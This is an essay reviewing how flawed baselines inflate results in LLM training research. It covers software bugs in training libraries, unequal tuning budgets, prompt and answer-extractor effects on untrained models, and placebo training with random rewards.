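The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made high learning rates unstable. The search found the best learning rate for AdamW in that code, but this was much lower than the best rate with proper shuffling, and more tuning could not have fixed the problem.

The usual way to train a model to reason is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). "Mixed-policy" methods blend the two, and their inventors reported better results than with the usual sequence. In the preprint *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found faults in the software behind some of the baselines, which affected several papers.

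One fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training programs split each batch into micro-batches, add up their gradients (the directions in which to move the weights) and then update the weights once. When DeepSpeed was set to move part of this work from the graphics processor to the main processor, it passed on only the first micro-batch's gradient and silently dropped the rest. With eight micro-batches per update, the model would learn from an eighth of the data.

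The other fault was in a program called OpenRLHF, which averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one batch has 100 tokens of solutions and another has 900, each token in the smaller batch counts nine times as much as each token in the larger one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and together, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, three times for each version:

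| Supervised baseline | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Dropped gradients fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Independent software (verl) | 53.8 |

This is a small factorial experiment. The fixes raise the score by 0.8 and 5.1 points separately and by 5.7 together, so their effects are nearly additive. The match with verl, which has different code, is good evidence that no other large fault remains. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the dropped gradients lowered only the control arm's score.

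The baseline for SRFT, one of the mixed-policy methods, used a learning rate a tenth of that in the other papers and batches twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the usual ones. The settings lowered the score about as much as the software faults did, and a reader could not tell from a table of results which problem was responsible.

After the corrections, the ranking for Qwen2.5-Math-7B looks like this:

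| Method | Six maths tests | Three tests of science and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT (published) | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT (published) | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Prefix-RFT (published) | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY (published) | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 |

The usual sequence scores highest on maths, but SRFT still leads on the other subjects. A version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 scored 55.6 on maths and used less computation than LUFFY or ReLIFT.

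Limozin and colleagues favour the old method, but they seem not to have given its supervised stage extra tuning, since they kept the settings from the LUFFY and ReLIFT papers. Their reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT are weaker evidence, because they ran each method only once and LUFFY scored 46.3 on maths, almost 4 points below its published result.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the usual sequence scored 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. The 21.5 comes from a paper that used a simpler prompt, and poor prompting can also weaken a baseline. But the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because LUFFY and ReLIFT scored only 14.4 and 15.6 when rerun with the same prompt as the usual sequence.

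These results undermine the published comparisons more than the methods. Mixed-policy training might still help a model that has already had proper supervised fine-tuning. None of these papers tested that, because the methods were meant to replace the two-stage sequence.

### What equal effort could mean

"Tune both methods equally" can mean the same number of trials, the same computation spent on tuning, or as many trials as each method needs to reach its best. These rules can disagree. Suppose a trial of the new method takes two hours and a trial of the old one takes one, and the best score found so far grows like this (the numbers are invented):

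| Trials | 1 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 52 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| New method | 45 | 59 | 61 | 62 |

With five trials each, the new method scores 59 and the old one 58. With ten hours each, the old method gets ten trials and the new one five, and the old method leads 60 to 59. When each is at its best, the new method leads 62 to 60. With only one trial each, the old method is better by a wide margin.

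In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) found that the better optimizer can depend on whether runs are matched by data or by training time. They compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image-recognition tasks, with 23 tuning trials for each method on each task and five final runs. With equal data, Muon did better on all four tasks. With equal training time, Muon still did better on the image tasks, but AdamW did better on both language models, by 7.0% and 3.4% on a measure that averages the loss over the whole run. Muon processed data at only 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed.

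That slowness is partly due to the software, though it still affects developers who have only a slow implementation. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by tokens because good implementations can bring the extra computation per step below 10%. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their timings to larger models.

Akhtar and colleagues also estimated how much a small tuning budget costs, by drawing trials at random from the 23:

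| Trials allowed | Average regret, AdamW | Average regret, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Muon's advantage on the language models at equal data was only 3% to 4%. If the average regrets held for those models, AdamW would be slightly ahead after a single random trial, but Muon would lead again after five. This calculation is rough because the regrets come from short tuning runs with one seed.

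As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, giving each method the same number of trials also does not ensure equally thorough searches. Testing five values of one hyperparameter takes five trials, but testing every combination of five values for four hyperparameters takes 625. A rule of equal trials therefore favours methods with fewer settings that matter. In Wen and colleagues' study, it would have favoured Muon, which had one hyperparameter to retune at larger sizes, over AdamW, which had four. Having fewer hyperparameters to retune is an advantage for a developer with little money to spend on tuning.

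Letting each method reach its best avoids this problem, but the ranking can still depend on the conditions of the comparison. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above an AdamW variant called Mars, while a parallel study by Semenov and colleagues ranked it below. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of up to 100,000 tokens, which suit a few graphics processors, and Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000, which suit a large cluster. Ranganath (2026) points out in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers, that an optimizer that needs less memory may allow a larger model or batch on the same machine, an advantage that a comparison at fixed model and batch size leaves out.

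Comparing the best-tuned version of each method, at every size for which researchers make a claim, seems to me the right way to test whether one is better in principle. For someone choosing a method on a limited budget, the cost of tuning counts as part of the method's cost. A paper can serve both kinds of reader by reporting the best score after each number of trials and the cost of a trial. Researchers already have these numbers after tuning, and software that builds and tunes baselines automatically could make them cheaper to get.

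## How the untrained model is prompted and sampled

When researchers train an existing model further, the usual control is the same model before that training. This control has no learning rate to tune, but researchers still have to choose its prompt, its sampling settings and the program that extracts its answers. Reinforcement learning can adapt a model to all of these choices, because an attempt gets no reward if the grading program can't find the answer in it.

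Part of a before-and-after gain can come from elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it already has. Suppose an untrained model solves 64% of a test's problems but writes a quarter of those answers in places the grading program doesn't check, so it scores 48%. After training, it solves 70% and the program finds all of those answers, so the researchers report a gain of 22 points. With a better prompt or grading program, the untrained model would have scored 64%, and the gain from training would have been 6 points.

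### Answers outside the box

An answer extractor is a program that finds the answer in a model's text. Maths models often write the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it, and some extractors detect only answers in that box.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) collected answers from models before and after reinforcement learning on maths and scored the same texts twice. The first scoring used extractors copied from public code, and the second used an extractor that accepts an answer stated either in a box or in an ordinary sentence. On three multiple-choice tests of general and scientific knowledge, the average gain for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the more tolerant one. By this measure, 82% of the 22.5-point gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%) came from a change in where the models wrote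 their answers. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them.

The choice of extractor can change the sign of the result. For one of the pairs, four extractors were run on the same outputs for 500 science questions. Two public extractors that read only the box showed a gain of 30.6 points, one that also picks up letters from the text showed a gain of 1.0, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" showed a loss of 1.8.

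This is a single-author preprint, and Lyu chose the prompts and which extractors to apply to which tests, so the 82% doesn't estimate the error in any published result. But for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, the share was only about 2% (−19% to 20%), because the untrained model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to.

Asking for the box doesn't always solve the problem, though. The share for the 7-billion-parameter models was still 79% with that request, compared with 86% without it.

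On maths tests, the same box-only extractors produced almost no false gain, because the untrained models already boxed their maths answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a large false gain on maths when the required format was different. They trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and tested it on MATH-500, which has 500 harder problems. Accuracy rose by 13 points when only answers in the trained format counted, but by 3 points when other formats counted too. The size of the false gain seems to depend on whether the untrained model already uses the required format, which researchers can check before training.

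### Thirty questions and one seed

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a model's scores change when only the test conditions change. They ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on maths tests, including AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. A single answer moves the score by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, and by 2.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40.

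| What changed | Largest difference in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computing cluster | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

The paper gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points, but no standard deviation for AIME 2024 in its table of final results exceeds 9. The 15 is more likely the gap between the best and worst seeds. Chance explains some of the difference between clusters. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points and each cluster's score averages ten runs, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by about 4 points.

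Random errors are as likely to hurt a new method as to help it, but a team that publishes only when its method beats the baseline will tend to publish results in which the errors helped.

Prompt format can systematically favour one arm. Instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests in a conversation, did best with a maths prompt in the conversational format they were trained on. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without that format. Giving both arms the same prompt can therefore be unfair, just as giving two optimizers the same weight decay can be.

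Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions, with temperature and top-p tuned for each model and ten seeds on the short tests. Some of the results were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before RL | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
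| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The reported gains of 10 to 15 points for the Open-RS models on several tests were not significant on retesting. DeepScaleR's gains remained significant, as did the gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 for models trained directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oat-Zero gained 7 points on AIME 2024 but none on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test.

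They also conclude that ordinary instruction tuning mostly beats reinforcement learning from a base model. This is true of MATH-500 in the table, but on AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and another model trained with reinforcement learning each scored at least 12 points higher than the instruction-tuned model. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions performed well. OpenThinker, for example, scored 88.3 on MATH-500, compared with 77.1 for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model it started from.

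### Seven papers with low starting scores

In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. The best known is *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), which reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves greatly at maths even when training rewards its answers at random. Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score in the Qwen developers' releases or in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the seven papers reported much lower scores than these sources.

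They could only guess at the reasons. The blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises their suspicions:

| Paper | What the training rewards or uses | Suspected problem with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Random or wrong rewards | Score far below the model's real one |
| *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* | The model's own confidence | Untrained model missed the required answer format |
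| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* | A single problem | Very low temperature, and different test conditions in the two arms |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | The model's own certainty | Poor answer format and no worked examples in the prompt |
| *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* | The probability of the reference answer | Temperature of 0, against the developers' advice |
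| *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | More concentrated predictions | Very low temperature |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Agreement among the model's own answers | Different temperature or prompt in the two arms |

The table compares the published gains from two of the papers with the baselines that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. All scores are for MATH-500. The *Spurious Rewards* rows use the early version that Chandak and colleagues criticised, and the last row is for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

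| Training | Reported baseline | Corrected baseline | Trained score | Reported gain | Gain over corrected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Random reward | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Reward for any boxed answer | 49.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| One training example | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

In *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, Graphcore Research does the same subtraction with round numbers and comments that it almost eliminates several of the gains.

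Chandak and colleagues report "quite a few cases" in which trained models scored below the corrected baseline. According to Baobao Algorithm Notes, one was the model trained on its own confidence, which scored lower than the untrained model did with a boxed-answer prompt. The model trained on its own certainty did not beat the untrained model's official score, which came from a prompt with worked examples, while the trained model was given none. Chandak and colleagues admit that this comparison is not fully fair, but they argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt.

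A more serious problem is that the subtraction takes the baseline from one laboratory and the trained score from another. If the better test conditions would also have added 15 points to the trained model, the original gain would be correct. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models, so they can't rule this out.

Untrained models score about 15 points higher under the better conditions, but the retests in *A Sober Look* suggest that trained models score about the same under either set of conditions. In those retests, three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning scored 76.5 to 79.4, close to the 78.2 in *Spurious Rewards*. One trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 73.5, close to the 73.6 from training on a single example. The evidence is indirect, because these are different trained models, but it suggests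 that roughly half of the two largest reported gains was real.

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues maintain that their Spurious Rewards results hold across several prompts. They also report that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Adding a sentence that proposed solving the problem in Python raised its score by 15.0 points, and the smaller model's by 24.2.

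Placeholder text can't teach a model maths, so the default prompt must have failed to elicit much of what the model could already do. This supports Chandak and colleagues' main point, even if the ranking of the rewards holds under every prompt. The final version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented at ICML 2026, still reports a gain of 29.1 points for correct rewards and 21.4 for random ones.

### Prompts that the software adds

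A researcher can unknowingly prompt a model through its chat template, a short program distributed with the model that turns a conversation into the single string of text the model receives. The template marks where each speaker's turn begins, and it may insert a system prompt if the researcher has not written one.

The template for Qwen2.5-Math-7B inserts a system prompt that asks for the final answer in a box. Lyu's "plain" prompt did not request a format, but the software added a request for two of the four model pairs. In a pilot, Lyu replaced this default with a different request for a boxed letter. On one test, the share of one pair's gain due to format fell from 86% or more to 31%, partly because the untrained model now often gave no readable answer. Replacing a hidden prompt can change both the size of a training gain and what it consists of.

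Hidden text also affects comparisons between different models. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the exact inputs for two model families. Dream's software adds the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", while LLaDA's adds none. Llama's template adds the model's training-data cutoff date and the current date. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) removes those dates to keep system prompts consistent across the models in the study.

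Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small model that can call tools. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) documents that when a developer supplies tools but no system prompt, the model's template inserts the system prompt it was trained with. Any system prompt from the developer silently replaces this default. An ablation that removes the developer's prompt would therefore compare it with the default prompt, though a reader would expect a comparison with no prompt. Pasting the default text back in as the system prompt doesn't restore the model's behaviour, apparently because the template then adds a blank line after it.

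Saving the exact text that each arm received would reveal all of these differences. Checking the baseline scores is not enough, even to confirm that the control is the right model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a study of training in several languages, reports that the researchers had compared their trained model with a version saved earlier in supervised fine-tuning than the one from which reinforcement learning started. Correcting this reduced the gain on AIME 2025 from 40.0 points to 1.5 and turned a loss of 0.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, into a gain of 9.5. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched, and the researchers found the error only from the recorded location of the model file.

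### When elicitation is the aim

A defender of these training methods could accept all of this and reply that elicitation is useful. Most users don't write prompts as carefully as researchers do, and a prompt that works well on one test may work badly on another. If a trained model gives its best answer to an ordinary request, its users are better off, whether or not the training created the ability.

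The untrained model with an ordinary prompt is the right control for the claim that training makes a model more useful with an ordinary prompt. The value of the improvement still depends on what training elicited. Putting an answer in a box instead of a sentence helps software that extracts boxed answers, but a person would have understood the answer either way. People do benefit if the trained model solves problems that it used to get wrong with the ordinary prompt.

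A better prompt or extractor costs almost nothing, so a developer deciding whether to pay for training needs to know what training adds beyond them. The defence also doesn't support the claim, made or implied in the titles of some of the seven papers, that training improves reasoning.

### Testing for new ability

To test that claim, researchers can give each model the prompt, sampling settings and extractor that suit it best. The gain measured under shared conditions has two parts, as it does for two methods that share hyperparameters. The difference between the models' best scores is the gain in ability. The rest is the gain from elicitation, which arises because the shared conditions suit one model better than the other. Researchers can only estimate the best scores, since nobody can try every prompt, and they should choose each model's conditions using problems that are not in the final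 test.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) measures the fraction of the training gain that an intervention on the untrained model recovers, and this measure can also be applied to prompts. If the placeholder prompt and the training runs in *Spurious Rewards* started from the same baseline, the prompt recovered 19.4 of the 28.8 points gained by training with correct rewards, or about two thirds. The remaining third does not measure new ability, though, because the trained model might also score higher with a better prompt.

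Several groups ran versions of this comparison in 2026. According to Lyu, two of them controlled the prompt format for each model and found that part of the gain remained. Wang and Heckel gave every model, including the untrained ones, a short round of reinforcement learning on the test's format and type of problem, and most of the difference between trained and untrained models disappeared. This is strong evidence that familiarity with the test matters, but the extra round might also have taught the untrained models some of the same skills, in which case the control received part of the treatment.

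Researchers can also give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%, chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as k grows. Yue and colleagues used this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) and found that untrained models caught up with the trained ones and even overtook them. They concluded that current training methods don't create fundamentally new reasoning.

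A model allowed many attempts can also succeed by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes a task with only 30 possible answers, on which an untrained model reached 100% when allowed 8,192 attempts. Random guessing would solve about 97% of such problems in 100 attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) points out that the success rate over many attempts also depends on temperature and top-p.

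The results also vary between models. DeepScaleR led its starting model on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points with one attempt but by only 0.2 with ten, which suggests that training elicited abilities the starting model already had. On AIME 2025, its lead shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2. In the *Cross-Domain* study, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version on AIME at every number of attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports gains at both 1 and 32 attempts when reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint saved during pretraining, though the result depended on the order of the training stages.

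Reading the solutions avoids the problem of lucky guesses. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) had readers compare solutions from trained and untrained models and identify the step that decided each problem. In one sample, which included only problems the untrained model had sometimes solved, 25 of 26 decisive steps also appeared in a correct solution by the untrained model. Restricting the sample this way made a high overlap more likely.

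A second, more informative sample had 32 problems that the untrained model never solved in its recorded attempts, at least one of which it left unfinished. All 25 decisive steps that the readers found in the trained model's solutions also appeared in the untrained model's attempts. The untrained model had stated 17 of them without carrying them through, and had used the other 8 correctly but made mistakes elsewhere. A better extractor could not have found correct answers in those attempts, but a higher limit on output length might have allowed some of them to succeed. Researchers should therefore vary that limit, among other conditions, before they credit training with a new ability.

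## Placebo training with random rewards, shuffled labels and matched updates

A trained model that beats a well-prompted untrained one may still owe its gain to something other than the lesson. Every training run moves the weights, strengthens some of the model's habits and gives it practice with the prompt, whatever the training data contain. A placebo for training keeps these side effects and removes only the information that the researchers credit with the gain. There are four common kinds:

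| Placebo | What it removes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | The link between reward and answer | Problems, algorithm, number of updates |
| Shuffled labels | The match between each example and its label | The examples, the labels and how often each label occurs |
| Extra updates | Any new data or targets | Computation |
| Yoked twin | The link between reward and the twin's own answers | Number and order of rewards, copied from another model's training |

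Write N for the score of the untouched model, P for the placebo-trained model and T for the treated model. Then:

T − N = (T − P) + (P − N)

This is the same split as for the memory module and the notes file. The first bracket is the effect of adding the information to the rest of the training, and the second is the effect of the rest of the training without the information.

### The two-gate rule

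İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content*, turned this split into a rule with two tests. A treatment must first beat the untouched model and then beat its placebo, each by a margin fixed in advance. If it passes only the first test, the gain counts as an effect of the treatment's form, not its content.

When a language model writes a program that fails its tests, developers often show it what went wrong and ask it to try again. İşcan tested this error information as the treatment, using 40 programming tasks that small models rarely solve. Every arm had four attempts per task, and İşcan counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the public tests.

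In the first experiment, a controller program chose which facts about the error to show in the prompt and what kind of repair to request. The placebo kept the task and the layout but replaced the facts with a block without content. The model solved 12 tasks with the placebo and 10 with the real facts.

İşcan's second experiment put the information in the weights by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 1,964 examples that paired failing programs with descriptions of their errors. İşcan also trained a placebo adapter on the same descriptions, each attached to the wrong task. The real adapter and the untouched model each solved 8 tasks, and the placebo adapter solved 10.

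Neither treatment passed, but this is weak evidence that error content is useless. The difference between 10 and 12 tasks out of 40 is −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −25 to +15 if the arms count as independent samples. The placebo gate in the prompt experiment required a margin of five tasks, or 12.5 points, so the interval still includes the effect the study set out to find. İşcan says 40 tasks gave enough power to detect such an effect, but the study's significance test uses only the tasks on which two arms disagree, and a lead of five gives p < 0.05 only if no task goes the other way. A split of 5 to 0 gives p = 0.031, and 6 to 1 gives 0.063.

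İşcan therefore calls the result a failure to confirm, and warns that the 8–8 tie does not show equivalence. To show equivalence, a study has to set a margin of difference too small to matter and find a confidence interval that lies entirely within it. With a margin of 5 points either way, that would take several hundred tasks.

Three features of the design also limit the conclusions. The models had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and may have been too weak to use a description of their own mistakes. The untreated arm in the prompt experiment was the same controller with its learning switched off, so the first gate there did not compare error content with a plain retry. In the adapter experiment, the prompts in all three arms included genuine error facts on the third and fourth attempts at unsolved tasks, so the real adapter had to improve on information that was already available in every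 arm.

An early version of the prompt placebo was worse because it removed the programming task along with the error facts, so real error content would have beaten it easily. İşcan noticed this in a pilot and restored the task. A placebo that breaks something unrelated to the claim inflates the treatment's effect, as a badly tuned baseline does.

### Random rewards across model families

The best-known placebo result in language-model training comes from Shao and colleagues. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and weights each by how its reward compares with the group's average. They then replaced the usual reward for correct answers with weaker ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the following on MATH-500:

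| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward, decided by a coin toss, carries no information about the answers. Rewarding boxed answers teaches the model the test's format. The rewarded wrong answers were the ones the untrained model had given most often. Shao and colleagues suspect that many of these were close to correct, and that rewarding them therefore still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

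With the coin toss as the placebo, the 29.1-point gain splits into 7.7 points from information about which answers are correct and 21.4 from everything else. A practical advantage of a placebo-trained control is that the low baseline score Chandak and colleagues criticised inflates the 21.4 but not the 7.7, because both trained models were tested under the same conditions.

The 21.4-point gain from random rewards is specific to one family of models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with random rewards, but only after 100 updates, and it gained 4.9 points on AMC, another maths test. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The OLMo2 models, whose training data are public, changed little under the random, wrong-answer and format rewards and improved substantially only when training used correct answers. Llama models gained little from the uninformative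 rewards or got worse. A team that ran the same experiment only on OLMo2 would have concluded that random rewards are a good null control.

The results also depend on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

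Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution and then makes up the program's output, since it has no means of running it. The habit helps this model but hurts some others:

| Model | Answers with code, before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Effect of forcing a Python opening |
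|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | −21.6 |

(For the 28.0%, a table by Shao and colleagues has 35.0%, but only the 28.0% in their text fits the model's overall score of 49.4%.)

Random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contain code from 65.0% to as much as 95.6%. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points, or nearly half of the actual 21.4-point gain. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved by no longer writing code. Across the rewards that changed its style, 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words.

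The Python habit explains only part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain disappeared, as expected. But on MATH-500, rewarding wrong answers worked as well with this restriction as without it. They suggest that training also discourages other bad habits, such as repetition.

### Why a coin toss can train a model

In theory, a coin toss should teach nothing. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, each answer y pushes the weights in the direction ∇log π(y), which makes y more likely, with weight r − b for reward r and baseline b. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the average push is:

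E[r − b] · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r − b] · ∇Σ π(y) = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities π(y) always sum to 1. Single updates still move the weights, but in no consistent direction.

In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Scores stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient closely, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another, so a placebo arm needs several seeds as much as a treatment arm does.

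Unlike the simple algorithm, PPO and GRPO use clipping. They often make several updates from one batch of answers, and once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction, commonly 20%, clipping blocks updates that would push it further in that direction. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token cancel on average while its probability stays within that range. Outside the range, only pushes back towards it remain, so clipping moves the probability back towards its starting value.

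For a token with a starting probability of 0.1, the limits are 0.08 and 0.12, and clipping can push the probability up or down. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can only push this token's probability up. Behaviours that are already likely can therefore become more likely, even though the rewards are random. In a toy problem with two equally good options, Oertell and colleagues found that GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while the simple algorithm did not.

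Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by preventing clipping in three ways. In one, they switched it off in the code. In the other two, they made only one update per batch, so no probability had time to leave the range. Without clipping, random rewards did not reliably improve scores, though scores varied so much between seeds that some runs still did well by chance. In their revised paper of February 2026, they give clipping as the main explanation.

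*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists two rivals to this explanation and considers the question open. One is that Qwen2.5 had memorised the test. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test the Qwen model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the memorisation account and studies how random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. The weak gains on AIME 2025 fit this account, although a code habit might also help less on harder problems.

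*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers the other rival explanation, attributing the gains to the strength of the model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the noise does less damage. According to the paper, the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

*Mirage or Method* (2025) focuses more on when such results occur than on how. It examined several surprising claims across different models and subjects, including that one training example is enough and that rewards need not be accurate. It used pass@k to measure how well each model could do each task before training. It found that many of the surprising results appeared only where the model was already strong, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards also worked elsewhere. A placebo result for one model and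 task therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

### The same noise for two checkpoints

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model from the answers it produces. They took two saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The earlier came from the end of its main pretraining, and the later had seen another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data, a stage called mid-training. Each version generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and both versions then trained on both sets with identical random rewards. There were 16 runs for each combination:

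| Source of the answers | Model that trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each set, both models had the same answers and the same coin tosses, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain why the later version gained more. The problems were newly generated, so memorised test questions can't fully explain it either. Better answers also seem to have helped, since both models gained more from the later version's answers.

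Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, a later checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction was a co-intervention in the placebo arm because it cued the habits the model practised, even though the questions were meaningless and the rewards were random.

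Mao and colleagues present random-reward training as a way to find abilities that a model has but does not yet use. They point out that the rewards contain no information about correct answers, which is true of each run, but the 80.0% and 68.5% are the best of 16 and 32 runs, and picking the best run requires the correct answers. The average gains of 4.5 and 13.7 points avoid this problem and are much smaller. For anyone who wants a placebo, it is more useful to know that the effect of random rewards can change quickly over the course of a model's training. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards did little. Later, correct rewards worked while random ones stayed weak, and from mid-training onwards random rewards could produce large gains too.

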